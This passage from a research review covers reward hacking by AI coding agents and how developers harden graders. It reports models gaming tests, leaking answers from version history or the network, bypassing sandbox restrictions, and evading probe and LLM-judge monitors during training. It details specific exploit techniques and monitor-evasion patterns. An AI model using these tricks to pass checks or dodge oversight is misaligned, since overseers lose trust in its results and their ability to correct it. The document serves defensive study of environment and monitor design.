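3. A reviewing model compares the task before and after the patch, and rejects patches that remove real checks or change what counts as finishing the task.
4. The system replays a collection of known good solutions, including the reference where usable, and all of them must pass.
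5. A fresh "solver" agent, which sees only the original instruction, attempts the repaired task and must pass.

If the patch fails a check, the fixer gets the evidence and tries again. If it passes every check, the system keeps it, adds the solver's new solution to the collection if possible, and starts the next round against the repaired grader. The loop normally ends after 15 rounds, or sooner if the hacker can no longer find a successful attack on a repaired grader.

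A task about fixing a calculation in Astropy, a library for astronomers, shows why one round isn't enough. The first list of files let the model submit its own tests in place of the real ones, so the fixer cut the list down to the one source file that needed changing. The grader has to run that file to test it, so the hacker added code to it that disabled the comparison function the tests relied on. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the hacker found a way to overwrite it, so the fixer built the comparisons into the tests themselves. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each attack led to another repair. Opus 5 failed to get past the final grader in all three attempts, even though it could read the grader's code.

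The solver in the last step catches problems that the stored solutions miss. In a task to build an image classifier, the fixer shortened the list of files to copy, and all 11 known solutions still passed. Then a solver wrote a program that depended on an extra file, "cli_tool.py", which was no longer on the list. The program failed in the clean container, the system rejected the patch, and the fixer put the file back on the list while keeping its new checks. Having a person solve the repaired task without seeing the reference would be a more independent check, but far more expensive.

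### Results on Terminal-Bench

The table gives Opus 5's success rate per attempt on the 102 tasks, with three attempts per task under each condition. "One repair" is a cheaper alternative that Zeng and colleagues also tested. The hacker collects up to 15 successful attacks on the separated task, and the fixer then writes a single patch that has to pass the same kinds of checks.

| Opus 5's attempts | Original task | Clean container only | One repair | Full loop |
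|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 91.2% |

The other two attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern. Sol's attack success rate with the grader's code visible fell from 82.4 to 49.3 percent, and Gemini's fell from 83.3 to 40.2 percent. For all three models, the honest solve rate changed by no more than about two percentage points.

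The 12.1 percent average represents 37 successful attacks in 306 attempts, and all 37 were on 18 of the 102 tasks. Opus 5 succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on those 18 and in none on the other 84. A lab that trained on all 102 would have some tasks that are now quite hard to exploit and some where a capable model would probably find the exploit quickly.

The single repair did clearly worse than the loop, but it cost $0.24 per task in model calls while the loop cost $1.45, so some of the difference may come from spending more. When Zeng and colleagues let the fixer make its single repair without the checks, attacks with the code in view fell further, to 72.5 percent, but honest solving dropped to 83.0 percent. The loop also had diminishing returns, with the first two rounds lowering that attack rate from 96.1 to 76.8 percent and the next 13 lowering it to 63.1 percent.

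Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. Without any of the checks on patches, the honest solve rate fell to 71.2 percent. Removing only the replay of known solutions lowered it to 87.6 percent. Removing only the fresh solver left it at 91.5 percent, slightly above the full loop's rate, so the evidence for that step comes more from cases like the image classifier than from the averages. Without the clean container, attacks using published exploits succeeded 82.0 percent of the time even after all the repairs.

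GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each rewarded attack was a hack or an honest solution, so these attack rates depend on a model's judgment. Its task was easier than that of Rajan's judge, which had to predict what a test would do, because Sol was judging attacks that had already earned the reward. But if Sol mistook a subtle hack for honest work, the hack would count as a failed attack. Subtle hacks are probably more common once the loop has removed the obvious ones, so the true improvement could be somewhat smaller than measured. The honest rates don't depend on Sol, because they count the attempts that earned the reward.

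### GPU programs and generated training tasks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on KernelBench and on SETA, the collection of training tasks that AI agents generated. The table compares Opus 5's success rate per attempt on the original tasks with its rate after the full loop.

| Collection | Tasks | Attack without hints | Attack with code in view | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
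| Terminal-Bench | 102 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench | 53 | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA | 155 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

On KernelBench, most of the gain against attackers without the code came from using the clean container and measuring speed outside the process that runs the model's program. Both changes came before the loop began, and by then Opus 5's unhinted attacks were down to 3.1 percent.

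The grader still has to run the submitted program to time it, which leaves many ways to cheat. In a task to average a large table of numbers, the hacker's program returned correct results when the grader was checking them and zeros when it was timing the program. The fixer made the grader check every timed run. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied new numbers for each run. The next three attacks failed and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found another exploit. It did the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work, which made the measured GPU time very short.

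SETA is the most relevant of the three for training, and it had the weakest results. After the repairs, Opus 5 could still hack half of the tasks without hints at least once in three attempts. The honest solve rate also fell more than on the benchmarks, by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that drop could again be wrong work that the old graders accepted. All 155 tasks were already known to be hackable, so a random sample of SETA would start from a much lower attack rate.

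Cost is unlikely to deter anyone from hardening a task. Model calls average $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. These figures leave out some of the calls for judging and reviewing patches, as well as the work of collecting known solutions beforehand. Even if the full cost were several times higher, it would be far less than the $200 or more that a lab typically pays for a task.

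### Weaker models against stronger attackers

Labs need graders that will withstand attacks from models they haven't built yet. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker model can help if it has information the stronger models lack. Luna could read the grader's code, and the stronger models usually couldn't. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from Luna, the loop became much less useful. The success rate of Opus 5's attacks without hints rose from 12.1 to 25.8 percent, and its attacks with the code in view succeeded 91.2 percent of the time.

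Most of the protection disappears once the stronger model has the same information, as the 63.1 percent figure shows. The 12.1 percent figure is closer to the situation in training, where the model normally can't read the grader but gets far more than three attempts. The model may also learn, without reading any grader, how graders of a certain kind tend to behave.

The method also has trouble with the hardest tasks, where exploits matter most, because the solver has to complete the repaired task. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept only tasks that Luna could solve in a preliminary test with the reference as a hint. A stronger solver would help, but there may not be one at the frontier. Luna also belongs to the same generation as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results may not extend to a much larger gap in ability.

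For some tasks, no grader can check whether the model did what was asked. Zhong and colleagues describe one that asks the model to destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. From inside the container, the result looks identical to ordinary deletion. The builder would have to redesign the environment to record the overwriting, or drop the task.

### What repair does to training

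A repair can affect training only if the new checks count towards the reward. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes strengthening the tests in several public training collections and reports that some of the added tests never counted. In the SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE collections, the grader counts only tests whose names are on fixed lists. Confirming that the new test file exists would not reveal this problem.

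Zeng and colleagues measured attacks but didn't train a model on the repaired tasks. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) did train one in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 256 coding tasks that they had built with eight kinds of loophole. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of honest and hacking examples. Across a run of ordinary reinforcement learning, 36.9 percent of the model's attempts were hacks, and by the end about two-thirds were.

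One method repairs tasks while the model is training. A program checks each passing attempt for signs of tampering, such as an edited test or a forbidden file. A suspicious attempt keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing by disguising what it did. A larger Qwen model then patches the task for later training steps. The patch takes effect only if the instruction and existing tests are intact, the exploit now fails, and the reference solution or earlier clean solutions still pass. The system also copies successful patches to tasks with the same kind of loophole. Hacking fell to 0.06 percent of attempts. On 120 new tasks, the model honestly solved 46.7 percent at least once in eight tries, compared with 21.7 percent after ordinary training.

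These checks also rejected all 448 repairs that the detector triggered by mistakenly flagging valid solutions. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that the checks must reject such repairs, because no patch can make a valid solution fail while the reference passes. But the proof assumes that the grader treats all valid solutions alike. That assumption fails on the 53 tasks that Yu and colleagues found, where the new tests accepted the reference but could reject valid alternatives. A false alarm could therefore lead to a harmful patch on tasks that allow more varied solutions.

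When Lu and colleagues repaired tasks one by one before training, they fixed only 9 of the 256, because the untrained model hadn't yet discovered most of the exploits, and hacking stayed at about 37 percent. Copying the early patches to similar tasks protected 192 tasks and cut hacking to 0.05 percent. Repairing tasks during training, without copying, kept hacking to 0.3 percent. Copying probably worked better here than it would in practice, since each kind of loophole appeared in 32 tasks by design.

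Lu and colleagues set aside another 32 tasks whose only flaw was that each had just two or three tests. Isolating the grader in a clean container repaired none of them, while writing new tests repaired 30.

Repairing a grader late can leave the model still hacking on other tasks. In one run, Lu and colleagues began repairs only after a model had learned to hack 88.3 percent of the time. Hacking on the training tasks stopped within two steps, but the model still hacked in 85.7 percent of its attempts at new tasks whose loopholes remained open.

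## What comes to light only when models are running?

General Reasoning, the company that trained Avalon-M1, audited its environments before training and still made 305 fixes to them during the run. Other developers also kept finding exploits after training began. A model in training makes far more attempts than a reviewer or an attacking agent, and becomes more capable as training continues.

### What one developer found during training

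*Avalon-M1* describes checks that the developers ran on the latest attempts every few days. They looked for records that should be impossible, such as an attempt with two final results, and measured how many attempts had crashed. They searched the model's commands and the environment's replies for suspicious activity, such as reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites. They also looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, a common sign of a constant answer, and checked the three best attempts in each environment.

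The table counts the environments that needed at least one fix of each kind. Some environments appear in several rows.

| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| The model could see reference answers, rubrics or hidden test names | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls or resource limits ended attempts | 49 |
| The grader scored repeat submissions again | 48 |
| The grader gave wrong scores, or the task was broken | 34 |
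| Input that the grader couldn't score ended the attempt | 24 |
| Agents working together interfered with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or the model couldn't see its results | 23 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Software meant to be built from scratch relied on an existing program or library | 15 |
| The model could recover the solution from files, version history or the network | 14 |
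| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| An LLM judge failed to give a usable verdict | 11 |
| The list of tasks was unstable, badly ordered or had empty prompts | 3 |
| The model's program stored the answers to known test inputs | 2 |

About 41 percent of the 147 environments leaked some form of the reference. Crashes and other interruptions were nearly as common, so a large part of the work was unrelated to cheating. The counts don't show how many tasks or attempts each flaw affected. Those numbers could vary widely, because the environments held 2.2 million tasks in total.

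Some of the flawed environments came from public collections. SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name after each failed submission. SWE-smith inserted its bugs as uncommitted changes, so a model could display a bug with one standard command and undo it with another. In a coding collection from MiMo, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks.

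One agent cheated despite a defence that the developers had built against that kind of cheating. The task was to write a C compiler, which the grader ran on a known set of test programs. A model could cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table, so the developers also tested each compiler on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. But the environment included an existing compiler, gcc, which it needed for other steps. The agent ran gcc on the known programs and stored the outputs under a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. Its table gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

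The developers then rewrote the programs more deeply, for instance by adding redundant brackets, and the table failed on 98.6 percent of them. They think the only complete fix is to generate new programs for each test.

One developer concludes that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many of the flaws in its environments were first discovered through the model's attempts rather than in code reviews. That conclusion depends on how thorough the earlier reviews were, and another developer's experience suggests that a dedicated attacker can find exploits that training hasn't.

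### Blocking one route to the answer

Closing one source of answers often led the model to use another. After General Reasoning removed later changes from the version history in OpenSWE, a collection of repository tasks, the model downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of one audit's 66 attempts. Those attempts scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Cutting off the network would have stopped this, but some tasks need to download packages, so the developers wrote rules that allow or block particular sites and addresses. Even an ordinary package service can leak the answer. For example, the public Go package service will supply a later version of the project the model is supposed to repair.

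Huang and colleagues describe similar searches on DSec, the system DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its agents. Agents installed newer releases of packages to look for the function they had to write, and scanned the network for sites with copies of the code. Inside the container, they searched the platform's logs for leaked answers and tried to forge requests from users. Some tried to overwrite the program that runs shell commands, to bypass checks or to insert commands into later sessions.

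DeepSeek then restricted access to files and communication channels. One agent tried to get around the restriction with a low-level command that swaps the contents of two files, which would have let it read a protected file under another name. The attempt corrupted the filesystem and forced the filesystem to shut down. Auditing the task's instruction, tests and reference solution would have been unlikely to reveal this weakness, because it was in the system the task ran on.

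Many other failures on DSec were accidents. One agent searched every file on the machine for a piece of text, and reading a special system file triggered a bug that crashed the operating system. Another started a command that prints the same word forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output. Huang and colleagues say their access controls address only part of the problem.

### Auditing before and during a run

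Xiaomi repeatedly tried to exploit its own environments before training its MiMo models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers first removed build logs, leftover patches and later version history from the coding environments and restricted network access. A "hack agent" then searched for remaining exploits, starting from examples of cheating in earlier training experiments, and found many that those experiments hadn't revealed. The developers fixed them and ran the agent again, exposing more weaknesses with each new round, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

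So training isn't always better than an attacker at exposing flaws, at least when the attacker has many rounds and good examples to work from. The environments may still have flaws, since the result covers only what one agent could find. The developers kept auditing trajectories throughout the final run because they expected a stronger model to discover new exploits.

During the run, a second model also compared the attempts at most coding tasks in groups of 16. It could read the code and run tests, and when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the training program set that attempt's reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts, but with about 25,000 attempts in each training step, there could still be nearly 500 per step.

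Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 12.7 percent of that, roughly $330,000, went to grading. The grading also included judging the quality of honest solutions, which seems to have been useful in itself. In comparison runs without this grading, models increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened validation or changed settings only for the tests. Such code can pass without using any exploit that an attacker would think to report.

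According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek re-audits a task whenever a new training run uses it, because each run produces new attempts to inspect. Before training, several agents try the task and another checks their attempts for errors, mismatched requirements and exploits. Even so, the developers "frequently" saw agents trying to hack the reward or accidentally crashing the environment during training.

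*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, divides its protection into three layers:

- Before an attempt, the developers remove files and version history that could reveal the solution, or build a fresh environment with only the necessary material.
- During an attempt, the system blocks forbidden network requests and commands, and tells the model that it has blocked them so that the model can continue.
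- After an attempt, rules and LLM judges look for cheating in the commands, outputs and submitted work. The developers exclude confirmed hacks from training and use them to write new blocking rules.

The third layer improves the first two, but only for exploits that it detects.

Developers also have to decide what to do when an attempt fails because something broke. IQuest's training program ignores environment failures that the model didn't cause, and discards a sample if the grader was at fault. DeepSeek counts an attempt as failed when the agent crashes its own environment, and sends an extra signal to the training program. Both policies are sensible if the developers can identify the cause correctly. If they can't, DeepSeek's rule could penalise a model for a bug in the platform, and IQuest's could excuse a crash that the model caused.

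Leading American labs have also reported reward hacking in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites OpenAI's accounts of models that flattered users or developed a fascination with goblins. It also cites cases of cheating on machine learning tasks by using the test data, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model. These examples don't show what share of the labs' environments were flawed.

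### How cheating changed between model releases

An environment that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor. The best evidence for this comes from benchmarks. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, examined 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Agents' Last Exam, MCP-Atlas and SWE Atlas, where models write software tests.

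A program first flagged signs of possible cheating, such as commands that read version history. An LLM judge then read every attempt, flagged or not, and a second judge tried to overturn its verdict. If the two judges disagreed, another model decided. The second review changed the outcome in 7.9 percent of cases.

The judges separated deliberate cheating from passes that only revealed a weak grader. To confirm a violation, they needed evidence that the agent had knowingly chosen a particular way around the task and that this was connected to the grade. In one confirmed case, the instruction revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code that the model had to compute. The agent made up a constant that produced a code starting with those six characters. Another agent passed after putting working tests in a new file when the task required an existing one. It shouldn't have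 passed, but nothing suggested that it was trying to fool the grader.

The table shows the share of tasks with a confirmed violation in at least one passing attempt. In each row, the first two models passed the same set of tasks.

| Benchmark | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% (12 of 49) | Fable 5: 73% (36 of 49) | Fable 5.1: 11% (4 of 36) |
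| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% (2 of 104) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% (71 of 104) | GPT-6 Astra: 0% (0 of 96) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% (1 of 78) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% (10 of 78) | GPT-6 Astra: 0% (0 of 68) |

Most of the violations on SWE-Bench Pro involved finding the original fix in the version history. Luo and colleagues also cite an audit in which Cursor, a coding tool company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The model looked up the fix in the original project's later code in 57 percent of the attempts and searched the version history in another 9 percent.

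The cheating rate fell sharply in the newest models, but the cause is unclear. Part of the fall comes from how the researchers selected tasks. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's cheating rate was 67 percent, so task selection explains only about 7 percentage points of the fall.

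The test conditions are a bigger uncertainty. Luo and colleagues used records of past evaluations and didn't standardize access to version history or the network across models. If an older model could read the history and a newer one couldn't, the newer model would appear more honest. The researchers therefore don't attribute the improvement to better alignment. The earlier rise might likewise partly reflect easier access to the answers.

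The judges' accuracy on borderline cases is also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The judges' verdicts matched their labels on all 31, but the other 8 were probably the hardest cases.

The rise in cheating is a warning to labs that reuse environments, even though the rates later fell. Fable 5 cheated on 25 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without a confirmed violation, while the reverse happened on only one. An auditor who relied on Opus 4.7's attempts would have missed the exploits in those 25 tasks. If newer models are now less likely to cheat, their ordinary attempts will also reveal fewer of the remaining exploits.

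### Repairs that left another route open

Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks and tested each repair with new attempts. In the first task, an agent had copied the fix for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, from the version history. Removing the fix from the repository given to the agent worked. The fix's identifier also appeared in a configuration file, but editing it there would have had no effect because the software running the benchmark never used that part of the file.

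The second task was to produce a digital model of an industrial robot. Three AI models had each downloaded an existing description of the robot from a different address. Blocking those three addresses would have left other copies available, so the researchers blocked all outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts. None of the nine attempts obtained the description, and only one passed, in which Fable 5 worked out the robot's joints from the supplied shapes.

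The third repair initially failed. The researchers blocked the command that an agent had used to read a hidden test, and confirmed that the command no longer worked. But the container still held another readable copy of the test, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy, no agent reached the hidden test in further attempts, and one passed without cheating.

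Repeating a recorded exploit can show only that one route is closed. New attempts are a better test, but a few of them can't prove that no other route exists. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining route, eight attempts will all miss it about 29 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the models and number of attempts they tried.

### Penalising or dropping detected hacks

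If developers can't remove every flaw, they can try to stop the model from learning from the ones that remain. During training, a monitor checks for hacking, usually with an LLM judge or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity). The training program can then lower the reward for a suspected hack (a penalty) or leave the attempt out of the update (screening). Xiaomi's grader effectively applies a penalty, and IQuest uses screening.

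The most careful comparison comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ten times under each condition. In their main environment, the model solved programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, but it could replace the function that ran the tests with its own. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten runs.

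Penalties could work in principle. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the model hacks. A hack scores 3.5 points and loses an average of 2.7 to the penalty, leaving 0.8. If the model solves 35 percent of the problems honestly, an honest attempt scores an average of 1.55 points and loses 0.3 to false alarms, leaving 1.25. Honest attempts score higher on average, so training should favour them.

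With the same rewards, the two options have the same expected reward when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the honest success rate. The monitor has to be right more than 82.5 percent of the time when the success rate is 35 percent, but this threshold falls to 75 percent when the success rate is 50 percent. This helps explain why hacking fell when Wong and colleagues added easier problems, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent. Only 60 percent of the unmonitored runs then learned to hack.

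The calculation assumes that the monitor's accuracy stays the same during training, which wasn't true of real monitors. With an ordinary penalty from either a probe or an LLM judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate at the start. Random mistakes give the model nothing to exploit, as is also the case with graders.

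When a probe monitored the model, the model first adopted kinds of hack that the probe already had trouble recognising. Later, its internal activity also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. When an LLM judge was the monitor, hacks came with more reassuring material. Explanations followed the code in 29 percent of hacks, compared with 5 percent in unmonitored runs, and printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 percent. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they probably don't account for all of the evasion.

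Checking the results with a different judge may not reveal the problem. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training. Three other judges not used in training also became 30 to 34 percent less accurate on the same runs.

Weak penalties from the monitor didn't prevent hacking. Stronger penalties prevented it more often, but with the strongest, which increased with the monitor's suspicion score, 40 percent of runs produced a model whose answers were almost all wrong. Screening with a probe prevented the changes in internal activity, but the model still learned hacks that the probe didn't detect. Screening with a judge didn't help. More capable judges were generally more robust, and models trained with them solved more problems without hacking.

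Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other environments. One rewarded medical answers partly for agreeing with the patient's suggested diagnosis, even when it was wrong. A more sensitive monitor and easier questions, combined with either a better judge or screening by a probe, reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In the other, models wrote short biographies and could raise their scores by inventing details. The improved judge cut hacking there by 86.2 percentage points, compared with 9 for the improved probe.

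Other experiments differ on how easily models evade probes. An earlier study of Qwen3-4B, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, found that its best methods prevented a significant increase in hacking and nearly matched training without the loophole. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), using a simple probe to lower the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs. Training the model's weights directly to lower the monitor's score was less reliable, and after 720 steps the monitors no longer flagged known hacks.

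*hacktrace* (2026) reports another success with Qwen3-14B. After ordinary training, 95.9 percent of passing attempts were cheats, and a strong penalty based on the model's internal activity reduced this to 4.0 percent. Weak penalties didn't suppress cheating, and the model learned to evade a monitor that checked only the words in its code. The size of the penalty, the type of monitor and the length of training all seem to matter, but none of these experiments used a model nearly as large as those at leading labs.

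How the penalty is calculated may also matter. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reducing a suspected hack's advantage (its score relative to the group) by a proportion worked better than subtracting a fixed amount. The proportional reduction fell mostly on high-reward hacks, which training would otherwise reinforce most.

Evasion also makes Xiaomi's low rate of confirmed hacks harder to interpret, because the rate would stay low whether the model rarely hacked or learned to hack in ways the grader couldn't confirm. The repair method of Lu and colleagues doesn't penalise suspicious attempts, so it avoids giving the model this incentive to evade detection. Wong and colleagues say that developers who do use penalties still shouldn't treat monitoring as a substitute for careful environment design. They could measure whether their monitor was working because all three of their environments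 had a known loophole, but developers often won't know the loophole in ordinary training.

### Changing the prompt

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, or even asking it to hack, and removing that instruction afterward. They hope the model will associate hacking with the instruction and stop when it's gone.

Khalifa and colleagues trained models in a number puzzle environment where a model could edit the test. During training, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the test would "pass perfectly" if the model did the task without errors. Two Qwen models then exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt, whereas they almost never did without the sentence.

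Jose and Stastny used more explicit prompts. They told the model that some environments might be vulnerable and gave examples of exploits, such as ending the program before the tests run. In one version, they asked the model to hack whenever it could, saying this would help the developers understand their environments, and called it "helpful, aligned behavior".

Inoculation prompting doesn't require a monitor, so the model has nothing to evade, but it also doesn't repair the reward. A model that hacks in nearly every training attempt gets little practice at the real task, even if it behaves honestly afterwards. It may be more useful to use inoculation prompting to limit the wider effects of hacking that developers failed to prevent than to get useful training out of a flawed environment. Telling the model to look for exploits could also help an audit, if developers read the resulting attempts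 and fix what they find.

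## How much human review does quality control take?

In most published reviews of coding tasks, reviewers spent between half an hour and two hours per task. The time depends on how many people examine each task and whether software first picks out the suspicious ones. Flaws can remain after review. Reviewers often disagree about what counts as a flaw, and an outsider who later sampled tasks from the best-documented repair found exploits in nearly a quarter of them. Most of these figures come from benchmarks, but one comes from a training collection.

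### The SWE-Bench Pro repair

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in several rounds. They began with 40 tasks whose reference solutions included test files or whose instructions didn't follow the standard template. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks for problems with difficulty, exploits or mismatches between instructions and tests. Engineers revised these in batches and reran the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed.

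Two more audits by AI agents then flagged 200 tasks, most of which must have passed the earlier audit. The first flagged 161 tasks. An agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. In the second, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and an LLM judge looked for failures caused by the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed.

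Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, judged every flag and cited the file and line that supported their verdict. High-priority flags got a second independent review and then a third from the project team. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. On 26 of those tasks, the agent had claimed that the instruction revealed the solution.

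If the instruction was at fault, an engineer edited it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new wording. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. If the fault was in the tests or the container, the team set the task aside.

The team repaired 68 of the 200 flagged tasks, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. A final review of the whole set added many smaller edits, mostly to the files that control grading. This brought the totals to 391 tasks repaired and 89 discarded, or 480 of the 731.

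The engineers worked for 404 hours, about 17.5 hours each. That averages 0.55 hours for each of the 731 tasks, or 2 hours for each of the 200 flagged tasks.

These averages may be too low. Dan and colleagues say in their abstract that the whole repair took 404 hours of labour, but in describing their method they say those hours were spent judging flags. If the second account is right, the total leaves out the earlier revision of 387 tasks and perhaps the final review. Either way, it covers only the contracted engineers, not the project team.

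The number of edited instructions also suggests that some work is missing from the total. By the paper's categories, 167 released tasks have an edited instruction, and Dan and colleagues write that a second engineer solved every one from the text alone. If each solution took 2.4 hours, this work would use up all 404 hours and leave no time for judging flags. Many of these tasks require changes to several files, so 2.4 hours is a reasonable guess.

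### Flaws left after the repair

Even so, Rajan's attacks found exploits in 23 of 100 repaired tasks, and another 35 were undecided. One passing patch added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Allowing for sampling error, the same attack would probably succeed on 16 to 32 percent of the 642 released tasks, or roughly 100 to 205. The number could be higher if some of the undecided patches are wrong. It could also be lower, because models rather than people judged the patches and may have wrongly counted some as exploits.

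The result probably has more to do with what the engineers were looking for than with how carefully they looked. They checked whether instructions and tests agreed, which doesn't require trying to pass the tests with wrong code. The team discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, but strengthened the tests of only one task, by adding a single assertion. Rajan's automated process has since produced a working repair test for each of the 23 tasks.

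### Hours and reviewers elsewhere

*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven software engineering researchers spent seven weeks and 882 hours rating 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public set of coding tasks for training agents. Two people rated each task, using OpenAI's 2024 scales for the clarity of the bug report and the fairness of the tests. A rating usually took 20 to 40 minutes, and a reviewer who moved to an unfamiliar project often needed up to two hours to get used to it. All the reviewers reported significant burnout.

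Oliva and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI's screening of 1,699 tasks took 2,265 hours. This is exactly 80 minutes per task, so it looks like an assumed rate multiplied by the number of tasks rather than a record of hours worked. Only 500 tasks went into SWE-bench Verified, so the estimate implies about 4.5 hours of review for each task included.

Other projects gave their reviewers different work. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three full-time annotators checked an AI judge's verdicts on attempts at coding tasks. For *UniCode* (2025), experienced competitive programmers analysed contest problems. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of consulting, banking and legal work, experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks completed a fifth of them from scratch.

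| Review | What people examined | What they did | Hours per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniCode* | 113 contest problems | Analysed each problem | About 0.3 |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 coding tasks, 200 of them flagged | Judged flags, and possibly edited and solved tasks | 0.55 per task, 2 per flagged task |
| *SWE-Cycle* | 946 attempts at coding tasks | Checked an AI judge's verdict | About 1 |
| Oliva and colleagues | 840 coding tasks for training | Rated each task twice | 1.05 |
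| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 coding tasks | Rated each task three times | 1.3 (outside estimate) |
| *APEX-Agents* | 96 professional tasks | Did each task from scratch | 1.37 |

How much an hour of review reveals depends on what the reviewer does. Someone who does the task from scratch finds out whether the instruction, files and rubric work together, while someone who only reads and rates it gives an opinion. In *APEX-Agents*, experts who were new to the tasks found a minor problem with the instruction, rubric or task details in 10 percent of the tasks they tried, although experts had already reviewed them.

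OpenAI hasn't published the hours for its two audits in 2026, but the number of reviews allows a rough estimate. In the February audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews. In the July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430. At half an hour each, roughly the rate for SWE-Gym, the July reviews would have taken about 715 hours. That is more than the 404 hours Dan and colleagues report for the same benchmark, even though the July audit didn't repair any tasks.

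These averages mostly leave out the time spent preparing reviewers. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks in 2024 to make an entrance test for the 93 developers they used. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) describes a similar screening of 2,456 candidate tasks in several programming languages. Its 68 outsourced annotators each received an hour of training, 14 experienced engineers checked their work, and 1,632 tasks were kept.

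Some projects require fewer reviewers per task when those reviewers are experienced. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a pool of 14 reviewers in which screening a task took either one senior reviewer or at least two junior ones. A panel then chose 100 promising tasks, and at least two senior reviewers examined each again, this time with records of models' attempts. They repaired what they could and removed 18 tasks that were still broken or had become too easy.

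### How often reviewers disagree

Oliva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on the labels. The SWE-Gym reviewers met at least once a week to discuss their disagreements, but their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 on whether bug reports were clear and from about zero to 0.39 on whether tests were fair.

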